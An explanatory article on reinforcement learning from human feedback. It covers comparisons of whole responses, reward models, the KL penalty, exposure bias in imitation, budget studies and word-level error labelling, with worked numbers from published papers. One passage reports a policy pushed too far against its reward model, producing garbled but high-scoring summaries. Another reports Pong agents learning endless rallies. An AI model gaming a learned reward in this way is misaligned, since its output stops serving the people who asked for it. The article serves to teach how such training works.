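# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: judging whole responses instead of labelling words

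## What does it mean to train a model by comparing whole responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on people's judgements of its writing. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, without having to explain why or point to the sentence that decided it. Developers collect thousands of these choices, fit a second model that predicts them, and then adjust the language model until its answers get high scores from the second model. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that this could work for simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI then applied it to text, and it became a standard stage in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

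Training a language model by comparing whole responses is a little odd, because the model generates text in small pieces, choosing each one separately, while the person judges only the finished answer.

### Tokens, and learning by imitation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. Software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the response to the prompt is complete. In reinforcement learning, any rule that picks the next action from the current situation is called a policy. A language model fits this definition, with the prompt and the text it has written so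 far as the situation and the next token as the action.

Models get their command of language from next-token prediction on enormous amounts of text. At every position, training looks at the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and pushes that probability up. Written out, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the text and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. A probability of 0.5 on the true next token costs 0.69. A probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.

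No term in that sum rewards the model for doing what a user asks. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, because the training captures the statistics of text while the user wants a task done. The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write demonstrations, which are responses for the model to imitate, and the developer continues training the model on them with the same loss.

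In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old man asks for tips before what he calls his first ever date. He and the girl will cycle half an hour to the beach. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." Supervised fine-tuning uses this summary as the demonstration. Given the post and the words "First date after 3 years in a", training raises the probability of "relationship" and so lowers the total probability of the other tokens. It then does the same for the next token.

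### Two meanings of token-level supervision

Training on a demonstration can fairly be called token-level supervision, since each token of the demonstration contributes its own term to the loss. The same name also fits a different method, in which the model writes the summary and a person labels individual words in it as good or bad.

Supervised fine-tuning and word-level labelling have little else in common. In supervised fine-tuning, a person writes the text and may never see what the model would have written. The data records which token the person put at each position, but not whether that token is good, and it contains no judgment of the model's own attempts. With word-level labels, the model writes the text and a person judges it piece by piece. An objection to supervised fine-tuning, such as that people don't always write well, may not apply to word-level labels, and someone who asks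 why RLHF doesn't use token-level feedback could be asking about either method.

In RLHF, as in word-level labelling, a person judges text that a model wrote, but the person gives a single verdict on the whole response. Chaudhari and colleagues contrast RLHF with imitation. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy behaviour that people like, without inferring what they like about it. RLHF tries to infer the objective behind people's judgements, in the form of a numerical score, and then trains the model to increase that score.

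### One post through the three steps

Training usually starts with a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The first step is to collect comparisons, in which a labeller reads the post about the beach and two summaries of it. Stiennon and colleagues print two summaries from their models. One, from a model with supervised fine-tuning only, mentions the poster's date with a girl he met a few days ago and ends "What should I bring, what should we do?" The other, from a model that had already gone through RLHF, opens "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach" and adds that he is a bit nervous and excited. The procedure can run in rounds, so an improved model's output may well appear in a later batch of comparisons.

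Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it would convey the post to someone who could read only the summary. The second summary includes the cycling and the nerves, while the first is shorter and keeps the fact that the two have only just met. The labeller has to weigh these differences and choose one summary, in this example the second. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sped up this stage by asking labellers to rank between four and nine responses at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

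Next the developer fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs out of the supervised summariser, with a new final layer that produces a score. The labels are choices, though, and the output is a number, so something has to connect them. That something is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

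$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the summary with the cycling scores 1.5 and the other scores −0.5, the gap is 2, and the predicted chance that a labeller picks the first is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts the odds of a win in the same way. Since only gaps matter, adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention at the average score of the human-written summaries.

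To fit the scores, the developer minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller passed over. With a gap of 2 in the right direction the loss is 0.13. Had the labeller gone for the other summary, the same scores would cost 2.13, and training would pull them closer together or reverse them. The formula has no place for a reason, or for a mark on any particular word. It has no place for strength of feeling either: as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a pairwise choice can hide how intense the preference was.

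In the last step, the reward model takes the place of the human labellers. The policy writes a summary of the beach post, the reward model scores the complete summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. This loop runs far too often for people to judge every summary, so the reward model applies what it learned from a limited number of human comparisons. According to OpenAI's web account of the summarisation project, training took a million rounds of writing and scoring, whereas the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released holds about 65,000 human comparisons.

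It is also only an approximation, fitted to the sort of summaries that labellers happened to see. So the policy does not maximise the raw score. It maximises

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. The second term is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). If the policy has become ten times as likely to write a given summary as the supervised model was, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the summary loses 0.23 from its score. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the text close to the kind the reward model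 saw in training.

Pushing the score too far can produce quite funny results. OpenAI's account includes one such summary of a post by a man who wonders whether 28 is too late to take up gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and the rest is worse.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the version with a separate reward model as standard and names direct preference optimisation (DPO) as the best-known alternative. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In both methods, people choose between two finished responses.

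### Backflips

The method began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed a general problem with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that reward down. Their examples were cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. If a person can do the task, a demonstration can replace the reward, but this doesn't work for a robot with many joints and a body nothing like ours. The researchers wanted a method for tasks where we can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it".

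A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each between one and two seconds long, and chose the better one, called a tie, or declined to compare them. Contractors answered in three to five seconds on average, so the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A reward model learnt from the answers as they came in, while the agent trained against that model. The reward model predicted people's choices using the Bradley–Terry rule, but allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Under that assumption, if the clips' rewards differ by 2, the person should prefer the higher-reward clip about 84% of the time instead of 88%.

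The main test used eight simulated robotics tasks with a true reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that had access to the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents improved on most of the seven games, and on the driving game Enduro they beat the standard algorithm because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. On Qbert, they never got past the first level. The robotics evidence is weaker than it looks, since each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the paper's authors did the judging on two of the eight tasks.

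In the demonstration people remember, a simulated one-legged robot learnt to do backflips. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, again with the authors as judges. Writing a reward function for a backflip would be hard, and a person can't demonstrate one in the robot's body, but they can easily watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues found that using single frames instead of clips would have required significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison, though less per frame. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, some agents learnt to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

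The 2017 reward model also differed from the one in the beach example by giving a reward to each moment of behaviour. The formula compared the sums of these rewards over two clips. The person judged a whole clip, but the agent received a reward at every step. When the method moved to language, the reward model scored only the finished text.

### From robots to assistants

That move took three papers, all from OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They got good results with 5,000 comparisons when the task was to continue a text in a given style, but with 60,000 comparisons on summarisation they got models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tried summarisation again with models up to nine times larger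 and much closer contact with their labellers, who preferred the results to summaries Reddit users had written. Ouyang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on the wide range of requests OpenAI's customers were sending, instead of a single task. Their labellers preferred the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Human comparisons in 2026

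At least one leading developer still uses people to compare responses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, mentions crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning. Neither statement gives the amount of preference data or the share that came from people rather than another model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists information from human trainers among its data but doesn't link it to comparisons. Outside those companies, some developers now use rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, instead of human comparisons. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers skipped RLHF because every training prompt had an unambiguous automatic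 check, which let them avoid the noise of a learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says preference tuning is often left out for reasoning and agent work because it "shapes taste well and correctness poorly". Even when developers do use RLHF, it may involve no new human judgement. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an RLHF stage that used an existing open reward model and prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, but left the dataset's human verdicts out of the training.

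## What goes wrong when a model only imitates human text token by token?

Supervised fine-tuning is much simpler than RLHF, so a developer who can get good human-written summaries needs a reason to collect comparisons as well. Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons at the start of their summarisation paper. The fine-tuning loss treats trivial and serious errors alike, the model has to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones, and it ends up writing in situations that did not occur in training. These objections are not equally strong, and the third has the most mathematical support but is also the most likely to be exaggerated.

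### The same loss for a synonym and a wrong date

At each position, supervised fine-tuning compares the model's probabilities with a target that puts everything on the token in the demonstration. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$, the cross-entropy loss at position $t$ is

$$\ell_t=-\sum_{v} q_t(v)\,\log \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})=-\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, $y_{<t}$ is the demonstration up to that point, and $q_t(v)$ is 1 for the demonstration's token and 0 for every other. The zeros remove all terms but one. How the model divided the rest of its probability makes no difference to the loss.

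Suppose a demonstration contains the sentence "The film came out in 1994." The model assigns a probability of 0.1 to "film" and 0.8 to "movie", and later 0.1 to "1994" and 0.8 to "1997". The loss is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30, in both places. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model will write "The movie came out in 1997", where the change to "movie" is harmless but the date is false.

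Training also pushes down the synonym "movie" as strongly as the wrong date, 1997. A language model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is $\pi_\theta(v)-q_t(v)$, which is 0.8 for both tokens.

This argument is a little unfair to supervised fine-tuning because it is based on a single demonstration. Over many demonstrations, some people write "film" and others write "movie", so a model minimizes its average loss by splitting its probability between them. Hardly anyone writes the wrong date, 1997. With unlimited data and a large enough model, imitation would therefore get the date right and allow either synonym.

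Real models can't eliminate every error, and the loss doesn't weight errors by how much they matter. Raising the probability of the demonstration's token from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.69, whether the token is a synonym or a date. Choices between synonyms also come up much more often than dates do. A labeller who compares two finished summaries can ignore a harmless synonym and reject the summary with the wrong year.

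### Poor demonstrations

A model achieves the lowest possible loss by reproducing the habits of the people who wrote the demonstrations, in the same proportions. If one summary in five ends with an irrelevant joke, the best-fitting model ends one in five that way too. Cutting the probability of a joke to 0.01 would improve the model's summaries. But its average loss on that choice would rise from 0.50 to 0.93, because the logarithm gives a large penalty when the model assigns a low probability to something people wrote.

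Developers can remove bad demonstrations before training. Stiennon and colleagues started with TL;DR, a dataset of about three million Reddit posts with summaries by the original posters. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, summaries with a certain amount of profanity, and summaries outside the range of 24 to 48 tokens, having found that those under 16 tokens were usually poor. This left 123,169 posts. Even then, labellers gave the human summaries full marks for overall quality only 23% of the time.

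The reference summaries for news articles were worse. A common benchmark, CNN/DM, uses the bullet-point highlights from CNN and Daily Mail pages as its reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to the highlights, scoring them 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54. The researchers were surprised, so they checked 143 of these judgements themselves and looked closely at the 20 in which the labeller had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because the journalist assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10 the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that imitates such highlights well will learn to add facts that aren't in the article.

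Picking only the most likely tokens can keep some rare bad habits out of the output. Stiennon and colleagues did this with all their models because it worked better than random sampling. But it can't help when the bad habit is common, and search methods that look for high-probability text can produce repetition.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token of a demonstration from the tokens before it. When it writes its own response, it predicts each token from tokens it generated itself. If one of them is odd, the model has to continue from text unlike anything in the demonstrations, which may make further mistakes more likely. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

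Robotics has the same problem. A good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of getting back to the middle. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) builds on an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell. Under that theorem, if a learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations the expert would reach, it can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps on its own.

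The reason for the square is fairly simple. The chance that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is about $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the learner never recovers, and all the $T-t+1$ steps from there onwards are wrong. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of $T$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, a response of 50 tokens would contain about 1.3 mistakes and a response of 100 tokens about 5. If mistakes did not spread, the figures would be 0.05 and 0.1. Ross and colleagues point to constructed problems in which growth of this kind does occur, so nobody can prove a better bound without further assumptions.

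Their remedy, called DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and trains again on everything collected so far. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the total then grows only in proportion to $T$. For language, people would have to supply the next words for many half-finished texts written by a model, some of them nonsense. RLHF instead addresses the mismatch by training the policy on responses it wrote itself. Stiennon and colleagues expected this to matter most for long texts.

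Some measurements on language models support the worry. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues showed that training on the correct preceding text is mathematically the same as copying an expert's actions. They then had the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 passages from Wikipedia. They used another GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, as a stand-in for a perfect writer. The accumulated gap between the two models grew almost as fast as the square of the length of the generated text.

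The extra error was modest, though. When the model always took the most likely token, it accumulated 61% more error than it would have if errors did not build on one another. With ordinary random sampling, it accumulated 39% more. Over a few hundred tokens, the worst-case formula would allow an excess of tens of thousands of per cent. The test also has a weakness, because the stand-in for a perfect writer also had to assign probabilities to text unlike its training data.

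### Why the square may overstate the problem for language

Part of the reason is that the formula counts any departure from the expert as a mistake, even a harmless one. A model that writes "movie" instead of "film" can still continue well, whereas a car that turns left where the driver turned right may go off the road.

The worst case also assumes that the model cannot recover from an error. Yann LeCun's well-known argument against language models has a similar weakness. He reasoned that if each token is wrong with probability $e$, a response of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is only 37% for an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this is accurate only when errors are independent of each other, whereas a language model uses its earlier output to produce each new token. It also cites evidence that error rates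 fall at certain points in a text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes, in its own version of the decline, that later tokens never undo an earlier error. In ordinary writing they often can, as when someone gives the wrong year and corrects it in the next sentence.

There is a more technical reason for doubt. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound starts from the rate of mistakes, and language models don't train on that. They train on the logarithm of the probability, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

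$$\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

So the token-by-token loss is also a loss on the whole response. Minimising it pulls the model's distribution over complete responses towards the distribution of the people who wrote the demonstrations. If $r$ is any measure of quality between 0 and 1, $\hat\pi$ the trained model and $\pi^\star$ the human writers, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r]-D_{\mathrm H}(\hat\pi,\pi^\star)$$

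where $D_{\mathrm H}$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In words, the model's average quality can fall short of the writers' average by no more than that distance. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the distance shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and that the length of the response need not enter into it. This requires the model to be capable of representing the writers' behaviour exactly.

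Foster and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to copy other networks. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not widen the gap between the copy and the original. On a small language task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order, longer strings led to worse results. They attributed this to longer strings needing a more complex model, and found signs of this in the sizes of the network's weights.

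Their theory has an exception that is awkward for language. If quality is a sum of gains and losses at each step and the expert behaves randomly, growth with the square of the length is unavoidable in general. People behave randomly in this sense, since two of them will write different summaries of the same post. The growth is linear again under a condition close to being able to recover from mistakes.

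The requirement that the model can represent the writers exactly is harder to satisfy. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when this requirement isn't met, as is presumably the case for any model trained on the writing of millions of people. They measured a model's error as its squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution. In the worst case, the trained model's error exceeds that of the best model in the same family by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. This holds for every objective that adds up losses token by token. Other methods can in theory avoid the growth, but the one they identify is impractical to compute.

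A small model trained to copy a large one is a good example of a model that can't represent its target. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trained a smaller model for text and images to match a larger model's probabilities, then measured how far apart the two were on 1,000 long responses, once with the correct text as context and once with the smaller model's own text. The difference between the two measurements grew with length. Errors therefore do compound in at least some current systems, but the evidence for language shows only moderate growth, and none of it comes from the largest models.

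### Sixty-one per cent against forty-three

A direct test is to train one model by imitation and another with human comparisons, then ask people which model's writing they prefer. Stiennon and colleagues did this with summaries of Reddit posts. They trained supervised models of up to 13 billion parameters on a filtered set of the posters' own TL;DR summaries. Their human-feedback models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, started from supervised models of the same size, so they learnt from the same demonstrations as well as the comparisons. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with those the posters had written.

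Human evaluators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback model's summaries to the original posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. A larger human-feedback model reached around 70%.

Length accounts for some of this. The human-feedback models wrote longer summaries, near the top of the permitted range, which could fit more in. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labeller's choice from which models wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, as if the lengths were equal, the larger model's score fell by about five points to roughly 65%, still well ahead of the posters. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

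Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The human-feedback models beat the supervised ones on all four, especially coverage. For overall quality, the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model scored 7 on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size. On news articles, which neither model had been trained to summarise, the human-feedback model averaged 5.25 and the supervised one 4.41. A third model, trained with supervision on news highlights, averaged only 5.40, although its summaries were much longer.

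Stiennon and colleagues also tested the loss more directly, by checking whether a supervised model gives higher probability to the summary people prefer. It usually should if imitation captures quality. When both summaries in a pair came from the same model, the agreement between the supervised model's probabilities and people's preferences was never high, and it disappeared as the summaries improved.

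| Model that wrote both summaries | Labellers agreeing with each other | Labellers agreeing with log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, supervised | 69% | 62% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, supervised | 71% | 54% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, human feedback | 60% | 47% |

The last column uses the probabilities of the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model. Random guessing would score 50%. The 60% in the bottom row has a margin of about six points, and people also find those pairs harder. The reward model still matched labellers on 62% of them. Larger supervised models did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

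Log probability is strongly biased towards short text, because each extra token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one. It was higher for the longer summary in only 26% to 30% of pairs, whereas labellers chose the longer one slightly more than half the time. Some of the disagreement in the table is therefore due to length rather than content.

The experiment also can't settle how much exposure bias matters, because its summaries were limited to 48 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound.

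### The missing baseline

The human-feedback models had an advantage besides the form of their data. Stiennon and colleagues paid labellers for thousands of hours of comparisons, and trained, corrected and sometimes dismissed them. The supervised models learnt from whatever summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. For a fair test, Stiennon and colleagues would have had to pay the same labellers to write summaries for the same number of hours, then train a supervised model on those. They acknowledge this and explain that it would have cost too much.

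Without that baseline, the gap between 61% with human feedback and 43% with supervised learning could reflect several differences. Comparisons may be a better kind of data than demonstrations, but the human-feedback models also had more data, and it came from people who knew what the researchers wanted. The Reddit posters had never seen the researchers' instructions, which put the essence of the post above brevity and style, so even a supervised model that copied the posters perfectly would have been trained toward a slightly different target.

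The judges came from the same group of labellers who had supplied the training comparisons, and they used the same standard for a good summary. This is reasonable if the aim is to satisfy those labellers, but it makes the result weaker evidence that other readers would prefer the summaries. The researchers checked some of the final judgements and agreed with the labellers 73% of the time, as often as the labellers agreed with each other. Careless labelling is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, but the check doesn't provide an outside opinion because the researchers had set the standard.

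### Equal budgets

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) came closer to a fair test in *Balancing the Budget*. They fixed the total number of training examples, at sizes from 100 to 20,000, and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. They ran over 1,000 training runs across summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone gave the best results. Beyond that, the best mixtures still included some demonstrations, but the share of comparisons grew with the number of examples. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations. Mixing helped least in mathematics, where the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

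Dropping demonstrations entirely was a mistake. An untuned model often answered a mathematics problem with just a word or phrase, and training on 10,000 comparisons did not get it to set out its working in the required format. Spending a tenth of the budget or less on demonstrations largely fixed this and raised scores on analytical tests by 15% to 20%. Imitation seems to be an efficient way to show a model what kind of response is wanted, and comparisons become more useful once the model produces such responses.

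Counting examples equally would be misleading if one type cost much more than the other. Raghavendra and colleagues estimated from published prices that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a human comparison. They also simulated cost ratios from ten to one down to one to five, on mathematics and instruction-following. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

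These results support the use of comparisons, but with reservations. The models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and GPT-4o rather than people judged the summaries and the helpful answers. The models learned from the comparisons through DPO and a related method, both of which use a fixed set of responses, so the policy never trained on its own fresh output. The study therefore leaves out the part of RLHF that should help with exposure bias. For summarisation, the demonstrations were again summaries written by the Reddit posters themselves.

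The source of the text a model learns from can matter a great deal. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human data with data generated and judged by language models, at matched cost. All the models went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then DPO, so the study does not compare supervised fine-tuning with DPO. It does show that training on a small amount of human data can make a model worse. Before this training, Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, beat the human reference summary 41% of the time. After 230 examples from Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, its win rate had dropped to 20%, and it took about 6,000 examples to return to its original level.

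With 12,000 human examples, Qwen reached 53%, well below what it achieved with a few hundred dollars' worth of machine-generated data. The judge was again a language model, which may be biased towards the way language models write. On a sample of 50 summary comparisons, though, it agreed with two human annotators 78% and 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 60% of the time. Summaries from 2020 may be poor training data for a capable modern model, whether it learns by imitating them or by comparing them. Neither of these budget studies paid the same trained people to write demonstrations in one condition and make comparisons in the other, so both lack the baseline that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford.

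## Why not ask people to mark the good and bad words?

Instead of comparing whole responses or collecting demonstrations, the developer could train on word-level labels. Suppose a labeller rejects a summary because it contains the wrong year. The labeller knows exactly which token is wrong, but the comparison records only that the other summary was better.

Training then has to identify the fault again, in two steps. The reward model has to learn from thousands of verdicts that people dislike false dates, and the policy has to learn by trial and error which of its tokens lower the score. Marking the year as bad would skip both steps. The mark means that this token should have been less likely at this position, and a language model already learns the probability of each token at each position in ordinary training. The developer could raise the log probability of the tokens people marked as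 good and lower it for those they marked as bad, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

Marks can also carry more information. A choice between two summaries conveys at most one bit, while picking out the one faulty token in a 48-token summary conveys up to $\log_2 48$, or 5.6 bits. Word-level labels also avoid two of the three faults that Stiennon and colleagues found in supervised fine-tuning. The labeller can mark a wrong date and ignore a harmless synonym, and because the model wrote the text, the marks cover situations that its own mistakes lead to. So the case against imitation doesn't show that people should judge whole responses instead of words. Cost is perhaps the most obvious other reason to do so, but it is fairly weak.

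### Faults that have no word

In the phrase "Portland, the capital of France", one of the names is wrong, but the phrase alone doesn't show which. In an article about Paris the mistake is "Portland", and in an article about Oregon it is probably "France". Marking only "France" as bad is poor guidance for a model that writes from left to right. Portland isn't the capital of anywhere, so once the model has written "Portland, the capital of", it can't finish the phrase truthfully. Training it to avoid "France" might lead it to write "Oregon", which is also wrong because Oregon's capital is Salem.

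Another difficulty is that tokens are often smaller than words. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained translation models directly on errors that professional translators had marked. They imagine a translation that ends "a blessing in disguise" when it should end "a blessing in adversity". A translator would mark "disguise", which the model may handle as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". Only "dis" is a mistake, because "guise" is the best possible next token after "a blessing in dis". A model that learnt to avoid "guise" there would get worse at English.

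Penalising each marked token separately would hit the wrong one hardest. Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.3 and then gives "guise" 0.99. A common penalty for an unwanted token is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability. The slope of this penalty with respect to the token's raw score is simply $p$, so training pushes "guise" down more than three times as hard as "dis". Zhang and colleagues apply the penalty to the whole marked span instead:

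$$\ell_{\text{span}}=-|w|\log\Big(1-\prod_{t\in\text{span}}p_t\Big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of each token in the span and $w$ is a weight for how serious the error is. The slope with respect to a token's raw score is now proportional to $1-p_t$, which is 0.7 for "dis" and 0.01 for "guise", so training pushes 70 times harder on "dis", the token at fault. This helps when the translator has marked slightly too much, but not when the mark is on the wrong name in the Portland phrase.

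People cannot mark a word that is missing. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten people, eight of them translation students, to mark or correct machine translations of TED talks into German. One speaker had said, "He killed 63 percent of the Hazara population." The German translation used a verb meaning "died" instead of "killed", and participants could mark that verb. The translation also lacked a preposition, but the interface had no way to mark missing words or wrong word order, and participants asked for ways to mark both.

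In longer answers, missing information may be the most common fault. For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), workers checked a model's answers to factual questions against Wikipedia passages and found that three-quarters left out something they should have included. Wu and colleagues treated completeness as a property of the whole answer. They trained a reward model on pairs in which one answer left out more than the other, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as ordinary RLHF. Their system is the best-known attempt to replace whole-response comparisons with finer labels, but it still uses those comparisons to judge completeness.

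A word's value can also depend on what comes later. In a summary limited to 48 tokens, mentioning the poster's age is a bad choice only if it leaves no room for his question. To show that, a labeller would have to mark down a detail that is true and well written.

Good words that follow a mistake may teach the model little, because they continue a passage that the improved model should never write. Zhang and colleagues therefore ignored all unmarked tokens after the first error. In English-to-German translation, this improved the score from 3.33 to 2.94 on MetricX, an automatic measure on which lower is better. This gain was larger than the one from penalising the errors. In Chinese-to-English translation, ignoring those tokens made no difference.

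### Disagreement about where the errors are

Machine translation offers the most evidence on whether people agree, because professional translators have marked errors in machine output for years to evaluate it. Under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they mark each faulty span and record the error's type and severity. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) gives agreement figures for English-to-German translations from the 2020 and 2021 editions of an annual competition. Agreement on spans was 0.46 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Agreement on whole segments, usually a sentence each, was 0.21 and 0.23. These figures use a different statistic, so they don't show that people agree better about spans. For English to Croatian, *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) reports agreement of about 0.5 at the sentence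 level. It also includes a sentence in which two annotators marked a word-order error in different places.

Annotators disagree partly because some are stricter than others. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that when an MQM evaluation was repeated with new annotators, the competition's original annotations contained seven times as many errors per segment as the new ones. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the annotators. Participants in Kreutzer and colleagues' study also disagreed about how much of a sentence was wrong. Agreement on the share of words to mark was 0.20 between people, and only 0.52 when the same person saw a sentence again. For corrections, agreement between people was 0.54.

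But low agreement on spans can hide agreement about the text. Two people might mark different names in the Portland phrase even though both know it is false. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual agreement statistics need a fixed list of items to label, whereas annotators choose how many spans to mark and where. One of the measures they use instead gives partial credit for shared characters. Two people score 0.41 out of 1 if one marks "Portland" and the other marks all 31 characters of the phrase, and 0 if one marks "Portland" and the other marks "France".

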